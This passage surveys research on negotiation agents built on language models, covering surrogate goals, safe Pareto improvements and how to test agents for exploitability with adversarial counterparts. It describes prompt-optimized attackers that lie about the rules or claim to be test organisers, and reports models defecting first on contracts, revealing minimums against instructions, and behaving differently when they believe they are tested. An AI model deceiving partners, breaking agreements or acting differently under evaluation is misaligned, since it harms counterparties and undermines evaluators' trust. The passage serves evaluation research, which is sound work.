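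The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda also notes a flaw in the published version of the more advanced procedure. That version offers the fallback unconditionally, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the counterpart's behaviour seems to fix this, but the agenda says the formal details still need checking.

The guarantee adds nothing in the division of 10, because a party gets 0 whether it concedes everything or fails to agree. Agents that demand 5 and 6 may still end up with 0 each. Renegotiation is most valuable when conflict would be worse than surrender, as in a war.

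### Moral hazard and two conditions on demands

People with insurance sometimes take greater risks, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Safe Pareto improvements can have the same effect. In Chicken, a negotiator could safely swerve up to 97.1% of the time because a crash would cost the counterpart 100. If both drivers expect a fallback of −1/−1 instead, going straight against this negotiator earns the counterpart

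(102/105) × 5 + (3/105) × (−1) ≈ 4.83,

far more than the 2 it would get from a fair coin toss. To deter it, the negotiator would now have to refuse more than half the time. Refusing has also become free for the negotiator, which gets −1 whether it swerves or not. If both drivers toughen their policies in response, each may end up with −1 where the coin toss would have given it 2. The improvement is safe only if it doesn't change the policies that go into it.

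A counterpart that sees this coming will join only if joining doesn't encourage the negotiator to demand more. The agenda states this condition in two ways:

- ***Participation independence:*** the agent's demands are the same as if the counterpart had not joined.
- ***Foreknowledge independence:*** the agent's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart would not join.

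Suppose an agent demands 6 out of 10 from everyone because it expects most counterparts to join. A counterpart that stays out also faces a demand for 6, so the agent satisfies participation independence. But the agent would have demanded only 5 if it had known this counterpart would stay out, so it violates foreknowledge independence. If the counterpart insists on 5, the two have a real conflict that they would otherwise have avoided.

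Participation independence is simple to justify because joining can't leave the counterpart in a worse bargaining position than staying out. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, renegotiation programs satisfy this condition automatically. According to the agenda, the argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, but a principal whose agent meets that condition knows that adopting the improvement won't cause extra conflicts with counterparts that refuse to take part.

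Foreknowledge independence is also harder to verify, because a counterpart can't learn from an agent's code what its principal would have done in other circumstances. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's worry that someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the AI, because they know it will have a surrogate goal. A principal could even make such changes by accident, by keeping whichever agents earn the most once conflict has become less harmful.

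One remedy is to give the agent its surrogate goal before it sets its own demands. An agent that minds burning $500 as much as losing $10,000 has no reason to raise its demands, but its principal would, because the principal knows that the burning is harmless.

These conditions preserve weak demands as well as strong ones. If a conflict-averse agent asks for only 3 out of 10, it must keep asking for 3 after the improvement. The principal may still bind the agent to hold out for 5, provided the principal would have done so without the improvement.

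### Objections and replies

A safe Pareto improvement is better than the parties' default policies, but a principal may have a third option that is better than both. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification. In the button example, the surrogate goal cuts the principal's loss from $4,600 to $600. But if fewer than 6% of counterparts carry out their threats against an agent that never pays, the principal would lose less than $600 by instead binding the agent to refuse every threat.

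The agenda describes two replies. Researchers can look for changes that improve on any original policy, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. Or the principal can split the decision, adopting the surrogate goal before considering other commitments. If it then decides that the agent should never pay, a counterpart that carries out a surrogate threat won't harm the principal. Baumann recommends the same order because threateners may punish anyone who commits to refusing, and the punishment would then fall on the surrogate goal. The second reply seems convincing for a principal that can act early, but counterparts must still believe that the surrogate goal didn't cause the refusal, so foreknowledge independence remains a problem.

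Acting early may be difficult because AI systems or their developers may make commitments that rule out these methods before anyone has thought about them. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a conflict then left no humans to ask, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible. It also leaves open whether surrogate goals have to come first, and reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument for renegotiation doesn't require simultaneous commitments.

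Others doubt that current work will matter, since advanced AI systems might discover these methods themselves and tests of today's models may reveal little about their successors. The agenda's proponents accept much of this. They expect advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and admit that evidence from current models may transfer poorly. But they argue that an early mistake could still rule out these improvements, and that the conflicts at stake are severe enough to justify reducing a modest risk. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, therefore plans to look for unambiguous mistakes in how current models reason about such commitments. These arguments support easy precautions, such as the exception for surrogate goals, much better than they support burdensome changes to how developers train their models.

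## Testing whether an actual agent is exploitable

The definitions so far assume that the agent's policy is known, which isn't really true of an agent built on a language model. Its designers know which instructions they wrote, but they can't tell by inspecting the model what it will do when a counterpart keeps refusing. An evaluator has to find out by negotiating with it, preferably using a counterpart that tries hard to exploit it.

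### The procedure

1. Fix the agent, including the model version, its prompt, its tools and how much of the principal's money it can spend.
2. For each scenario, write down both parties' breakdown payoffs and the benchmark payoff.
3. Search for the counterpart that earns the most against the agent.
4. Repeat the search with a counterpart that may lie, and again with one that may make threats.
5. Run cross-play with sincere counterparts that hold other views of fairness, and record how much surplus the two sides lose.

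Fixing the agent means fixing its policy but not its random draws. Suppose an agent accepts a demand for 6 out of 10 five times out of six. If every test reuses the same random seed, the counterpart may find a demand that the agent always accepts under that seed, and the agent will look more exploitable than it is. If the agent remembers earlier negotiations, how it learns from them is part of its policy. The counterpart should then be able to plan across a series of deals, since an optimizer beats a learning agent by planning this way.

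The second step comes before any negotiation because the benchmark is a judgement, which would be easy to adjust to fit the results after seeing them. The evaluator should use the principal's payoffs and set a benchmark for each side, so that a counterpart that finds a deal better for everyone doesn't count as an exploiter.

### Why the result needs two numbers

The evaluator should report both the best-response gain and the surplus lost, because a useless agent can get a perfect score on either one alone. In the division of 10, an agent that refuses every offer has a best-response gain of −5, the best possible score, while an agent that accepts every offer never loses any surplus.

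The table does this for three responders. The benchmark is 5. The sincere counterparts are split equally between those who believe their fair share is 5, 6 and 7, and each demands only that share. The third responder follows the probabilistic acceptance rule at its limit, so it accepts a demand for 6 with probability 5/6 and a demand for 7 with probability 5/7.

| Responder | Best-response gain | Average surplus lost with sincere counterparts | Principal's average with sincere counterparts |
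|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything | 5 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Accepts only 5 or more | 0 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| Accepts unfair demands with a limited probability | 0 | 1.51 | 3.49 |

The third responder is better than the second, since it loses less surplus and is no more exploitable. Choosing between the first and the third also requires knowing how many counterparts will study the agent. A counterpart that studies the agent takes everything from the first responder but only 5 from the third. If a fraction s of counterparts study the agent and the rest are sincere, the principal averages 4(1 − s) with the first responder and 5s + 3.49(1 − s) with the third. The third is better when s is above about 9%.

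The surplus lost depends on which counterparts are in the sample. If every sincere counterpart thought 5/5 was fair, all three responders would lose nothing. Publishing the loss for each kind of counterpart is therefore better than publishing only an average over a mixture the evaluator chose.

### Training a counterpart against the fixed agent

Computing an exact best response means working through every situation that could arise, which is impossible in a large game. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, and a negotiation in ordinary language has no clear limit on their number. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an opponent instead. If the tested agent's policy is fixed, the opponent can treat that agent as part of its environment and improve against it by trial and error, using reinforcement learning.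 Their opponent also searches ahead before each move, using its knowledge of the agent's policy to guess which cards the agent holds. They call the result an *approximate best response*.

The method was developed for zero-sum games. In a negotiation, an attacker that wants to minimise the agent's payoff can refuse every deal, which reveals nothing about the agent. The evaluator should therefore reward the attacker for its own payoff.

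**The test gives only a lower bound on the agent's best-response gain.** If the trained counterpart averages 7 out of 10, the gain is at least 2, because a better counterpart might have earned more. If the trained counterpart averages 5, the agent may be firm or the training may have failed, so the test can't show that an agent is non-exploitable. Even the lower bound holds only if the evaluator measures the winning counterpart again in new negotiations, because the best of many candidates will have scored well partly by luck.

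Testing the method on players whose exploitability is already known shows how much it misses. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, Timbers and colleagues' attackers found between 86% and almost 100% of the exploitability. In a much larger simplified version of no-limit hold'em, their attacker found all the exploitability of a player that always folds and 99% of that of a player that acts at random. Against a player that always calls, it won only 1.61 big blinds per game of a possible 2.33, or 69%. An older method based on poker rules of thumb found 99% against the player that always calls, but only 65% against the random player. Each attacker missed some exploitability that the other found, so an evaluator should use several attackers and report the largest gain.

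The evaluator doesn't need to search for weaknesses if a short program makes the final decision to accept or refuse and the language model only handles the conversation. The evaluator can then read the acceptance probability p(y) for every demand y from the program and find the largest value of y × p(y). If the counterpart can make another demand after a refusal, the calculation has to include later demands too. A principal that wants more assurance than a failed search can provide has good reason to build the agent this way.

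### Optimising a counterpart for profit

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi et al., 2026) applied the same idea to language models. The agent being tested negotiated against GPT-5.2, whose prompt a search program kept rewriting. In each of five rounds, the program wrote three variants of every surviving prompt, tested each variant against the fixed agent, and kept the four that earned the most. The program used no list of known attacks, and nobody judged the transcripts.

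In their bargaining game, the two sides divide 100 in at most ten turns. Each has costs of 30, so an agreement creates a surplus of 40, and an even split gives each side 20, which we use as the benchmark. The table shows averages over 20 negotiations with each agent.

| Agent tested | Counterpart before the search | Counterpart after the search | Agent after the search | Best-response gain is at least |
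|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 44.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 37.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 19.1 |

Before the search, all six agents appeared to bargain fairly. Afterwards, all six averaged less than their breakdown payoff, which they could have secured by refusing every offer. Securing that payoff is the weakest standard for a single negotiation. A price floor at cost would have prevented these losses.

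The last column combines how often an agent reaches a deal with how much it gives away in each deal, so GPT-5.2 seems the least exploitable there even though it gave away almost as much as the weaker agents whenever it agreed. The two sides' averages add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that only 13 of the 20 negotiations ended in a deal. In those 13, the counterpart averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 about −20. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the counterpart's average runs from about 25 to 53, so the gain could be as low as 5.

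Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when the counterpart was buying a service that cost the seller 40 and was worth 80 to the buyer. The buyer's average profit rose from 18–29 to 37–60 across the six agents, and it exceeded the entire surplus of 40 against five of them.

Each agent then read the transcripts of its worst deals and wrote itself a short list of rules. With these rules in its prompt, every agent made a profit against the same counterpart, but only between 1.6 and 9.3, well below an even split. Passing a test against an old attacker is also weak evidence of safety, because the attacker's prompt was fitted to the agent before the repair. An evaluator should run the search again after every repair. Preliminary results suggest that most of the repaired agents withstand a new search, though some needed further rounds.

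### Lies and threats in separate runs

Many of the winning prompts in these experiments depended on lies about the rules. Some were written as if they came from the organisers of the test, and others included the false claim that the display had swapped the two sides' shares. The designer therefore can't tell from a gain of 45 whether the agent bargains weakly or believes whatever it reads, and the two problems need different fixes.

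Running the search under several sets of rules shows which of the counterpart's tactics work against the agent. In the first run, the counterpart can make any offer, but software fills in its true alternatives and the counterpart can't send other messages. In the second, it can misstate its own situation. In the third, it can say anything, including falsehoods about the rules. In the fourth, it can make binding threats to harm the principal but can't lie. Suppose the counterpart earns 5 in the first run, 7 when it can misstate its situation and 5 when it can make threats. The agent then needs a better way of checking claims, but the designer doesn't need to change how it responds to threats.

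These comparisons can mislead because the threat gain is the difference between two maximum payoffs, and each search finds only a lower bound on its maximum. The difference between the two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true gain. If the search without threats goes badly, the agent will seem more vulnerable to threats than it is. To reduce this error, the evaluator can give every run the same search budget and start each permissive run from the best counterpart found in the restricted one.

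Honest persuasion may be much less dangerous than deception. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) studied agents that asked another agent for something it held and were forbidden to threaten, coerce or deceive. It found that rephrasing a request gained little, while the choice of model on the receiving side mattered more. Wang and colleagues' counterparts were free to lie and gained a great deal. The two experiments used different tasks, so they are only weak evidence that deception explains the difference, but they are a good reason to measure honest persuasion and deception separately.

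### Cross-play with sincere counterparts

An agent may have passed the search by refusing nearly everything, so the last step tests it with counterparts that aren't trying to exploit it. Suppose two firms save 10 by sharing a lorry. One ships 60% of the goods and asks for 6, because it believes savings should be split by volume. It would settle at once with a partner that shared this view. The evaluator should build a counterpart like this for each principle of fairness the agent is likely to meet, and shouldn't let these counterparts adapt to the agent. Losses can be large when agents follow different norms, as in Stastny and colleagues' experiments, where separately trained agents punished each other for doing so.

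Counting agreements is a poor substitute for measuring surplus. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini in five-party negotiations. With reasoning switched off, the model reached agreement 99.5% of the time, but in about two thirds of those agreements a party accepted a deal worse than its breakdown payoff. With reasoning switched on, the agreement rate fell only to 95.5%, while the share of agreements that left a party worse off than its breakdown payoff fell to 15%.

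A deal can also lose its value after the parties sign it. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated trade talks among six countries, then calculated the outcomes after accounting for limited production capacity and the effects on other countries. One language-model agent reached agreement 75% of the time, but its country's economy scored only 57.1 out of 100. An agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8. Delay can also reduce a deal's value, so the evaluator should follow Liang and Xu in reporting the share of the possible surplus the parties achieved, both before and after subtracting the loss from delay.

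### How a test can mislead

Weak attackers make an agent look safer than it is. When Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against an AlphaZero-type chess program, it learned to beat an early version but made no progress against later ones. They think the attacker never won a game at the start and so had nothing to learn from. An attacker that bargains with a firm agent can get stuck in the same way if every ambitious demand fails. The evaluator can help by starting the attacker with prompts that have worked against other agents, or by first training it against a softer version of the same agent.

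Using an ordinary language model as the attacker is especially unreliable. Cosentino and colleagues had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored each party's result from 0 (walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the *buyer's* average score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, although the seller's loss could be chance. Sellers used the information to decide what to concede, and those that gave up their preferred model or interior got almost no improvement in price. Requiring both agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient. An evaluator who gives an ordinary model a complete description of the agent's preferences may therefore see no exploitation, even if a better opponent could exploit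 the agent.

Test results also go out of date as counterparts improve, so an agent needs retesting when stronger models become available to the other side. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total value of deals but also took more of it from weaker counterparts, and the change from fair to exploitative play occurred within the capability range of current models. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help it bargain.

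The opposite error is also possible, because an attacker can win by exploiting the scoring instead of the agent. Once fully trained, Timbers and colleagues' attacker beat a strong Go program every time, but only by steering towards positions that the program misjudged at the end of the game. The weakness was real under the test's rules, but human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the program as the winner. Testers should read the transcripts of the attacker's wins before concluding that an agent is exploitable.

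**An agent may behave differently when tested.** It might refuse bad offers because it recognises a test, then accept them from a real customer. It might also concede more because it believes it is being tested. Some of the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments accepted terrible offers after the counterpart told them that they were in a test that rewarded quick agreement. An evaluator can build scenarios from records of real negotiations, run them with and without signs that they are a test, and later compare the agent's concessions in the test with those it makes in use. The evaluator can also change the story while keeping the payoffs the same.

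**Benchmarks chosen after the fact** can turn a failure into a pass. Kimi-K2's counterpart earned 42.4 in the bargaining game, which is 22.4 above an even split but only 2.4 above the full surplus of 40. An evaluator who chose the second benchmark after seeing this result could call the agent almost unexploitable. Similarly, in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a negotiator to judge a partly finished set of deals and found that none was best in every type of game. They advise comparing methods only under one fixed set of rules. If reasonable people disagree about the fair benchmark, the evaluator can name two or three in advance and report the counterpart's gain over each.

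Even an otherwise sound test is unreliable if it uses too few trials, especially when the agent randomises. If an agent accepts a demand for 6 with probability 5/6, its acceptance rate in 20 trials will typically fall between about 67% and 100%. The evaluator then can't tell it apart from an agent that accepts 90% of the time and so lets the counterpart average 5.4. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error shrinks to about 2.3 percentage points.

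### Concession and defection in recent models

Two groups of researchers seem to have reached opposite conclusions about how easy language models are to exploit. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference, tested models in auctions, markets and public goods games that were simple enough to calculate the equilibria. It compared the models' results with those equilibria and set the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, were swayed by opening offers and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes.

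Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found them fairly robust. In their simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, while prices change and ingredients spoil. To study the second stage alone, the researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired each model with simple programs. One program kept its side of the contract as long as the model did, and another did nothing from the start.

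When the other side broke the contract, the models responded in kind in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, but some were slow to do so. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 before it stopped producing for a customer that never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

The models were much less reliable with partners that kept their word. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest rate of defecting first, at 16% of games as a supplier, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, at 90% as a customer. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods, and earned about 6% more than a program that always honoured its contracts. Easier contracts didn't make the models more honest. Telling them not to defect, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut first defections to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but also reduced their earnings. The same tendency appeared when the story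 changed from catering to hotel cleaning or AI hosting. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an ordinary model will be a sincere counterpart for cross-play.

The disagreement mostly disappears once we separate making a deal from carrying it out. The workshop paper is about the terms that models accept, while the claim of robustness is about how they react when a partner stops paying or delivering. An open breach is easy to recognise and the right response is obvious, but a low offer breaks no rule, so the agent has to decide for itself that refusing is worth the risk. A model can therefore handle breaches well and still accept bad terms.

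The negotiation half of Sajja and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15.1% of the contracts weren't expected to benefit both sides. In one of the settings with the most uncertainty, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that were expected, on average, to benefit both sides. The models also often passed over a proposal and later accepted a worse one. No contract included a clause for what to do if something went wrong unless the prompt encouraged it.

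The program that did nothing was also a crude exploiter. A cleverer one might deliver slightly less than it had promised each week and always give an excuse. The 89.5% to 100% figure is little evidence of how the models would handle that. Finding out would require a search for the counterpart that exploits them most effectively.

Anchoring, the pull of the first number mentioned, appears in several of these experiments. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people and small OpenAI models in a sale where the seller could accept any price of $225,000 or more. People opened near the middle of the range of possible deals and settled at about $230,000. The model buyers all opened at the seller's minimum of $225,000, and two of the models tended to settle there whichever side they played, which left the seller with no surplus. Several model sellers revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.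 These models are old and small, but the test is easy to repeat with any new agent by varying only the opening offer.

### Recognising an opponent without resisting it

Asking an agent whether its counterpart is trustworthy isn't an adequate test either. Sarker and colleagues had five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each deal covered five issues and needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted each other and carried the scores into the next.

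In the main setting, the honest agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy party in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Yet having these scores didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. Some honest parties rejected good proposals from partners they trusted because they hoped for better terms. Others assumed the saboteur's refusal had blocked the deal, though the four honest parties could have passed it without the saboteur's vote. Sarker and colleagues call the agreements that agents miss by not making the best use of their trust the *trust–agreement gap*.

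Explicit instructions on how to use the scores raised Grok 4.1 Fast's agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5% without any trust scores to 68.5%. To check whether better scores or better use of them had caused this, the researchers gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed ones had formed. With the same scores, the instructed agents' agreement rate was 16.5 to 30.5 points higher in the setting with fewer hard bargainers. Instructions combined with random scores brought no significant improvement, so the agents needed both the instructions and informative scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but gained much less from them. An evaluator should therefore judge an agent by what it accepts from a manipulative counterpart, even if the agent can describe the manipulation perfectly.

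### Which models principals would choose

Another kind of test measures how a whole set of agents would fare against each other. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, first presented at a workshop in 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had language models divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They treated the choice of a model as a move in a *meta-game*, estimated the payoffs for each pair of models, and looked for equilibria among these models, much as the analysis of the 2022 ANAC entrants did for MiCRO.

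Suppose, for example, that two soft agents split 10 evenly, a firm agent gets 7 against a soft one, which gets the remaining 3, and two firm agents get nothing. If 40% of principals choose the firm agent, it averages 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, and the soft agent averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. Nobody gains by switching, so the soft agent belongs to the equilibrium even though every firm agent gets 7 against it. A place in the equilibrium therefore doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit, but this kind of analysis is useful for predicting which agents a market will contain, and so for choosing realistic partners for cross-play.
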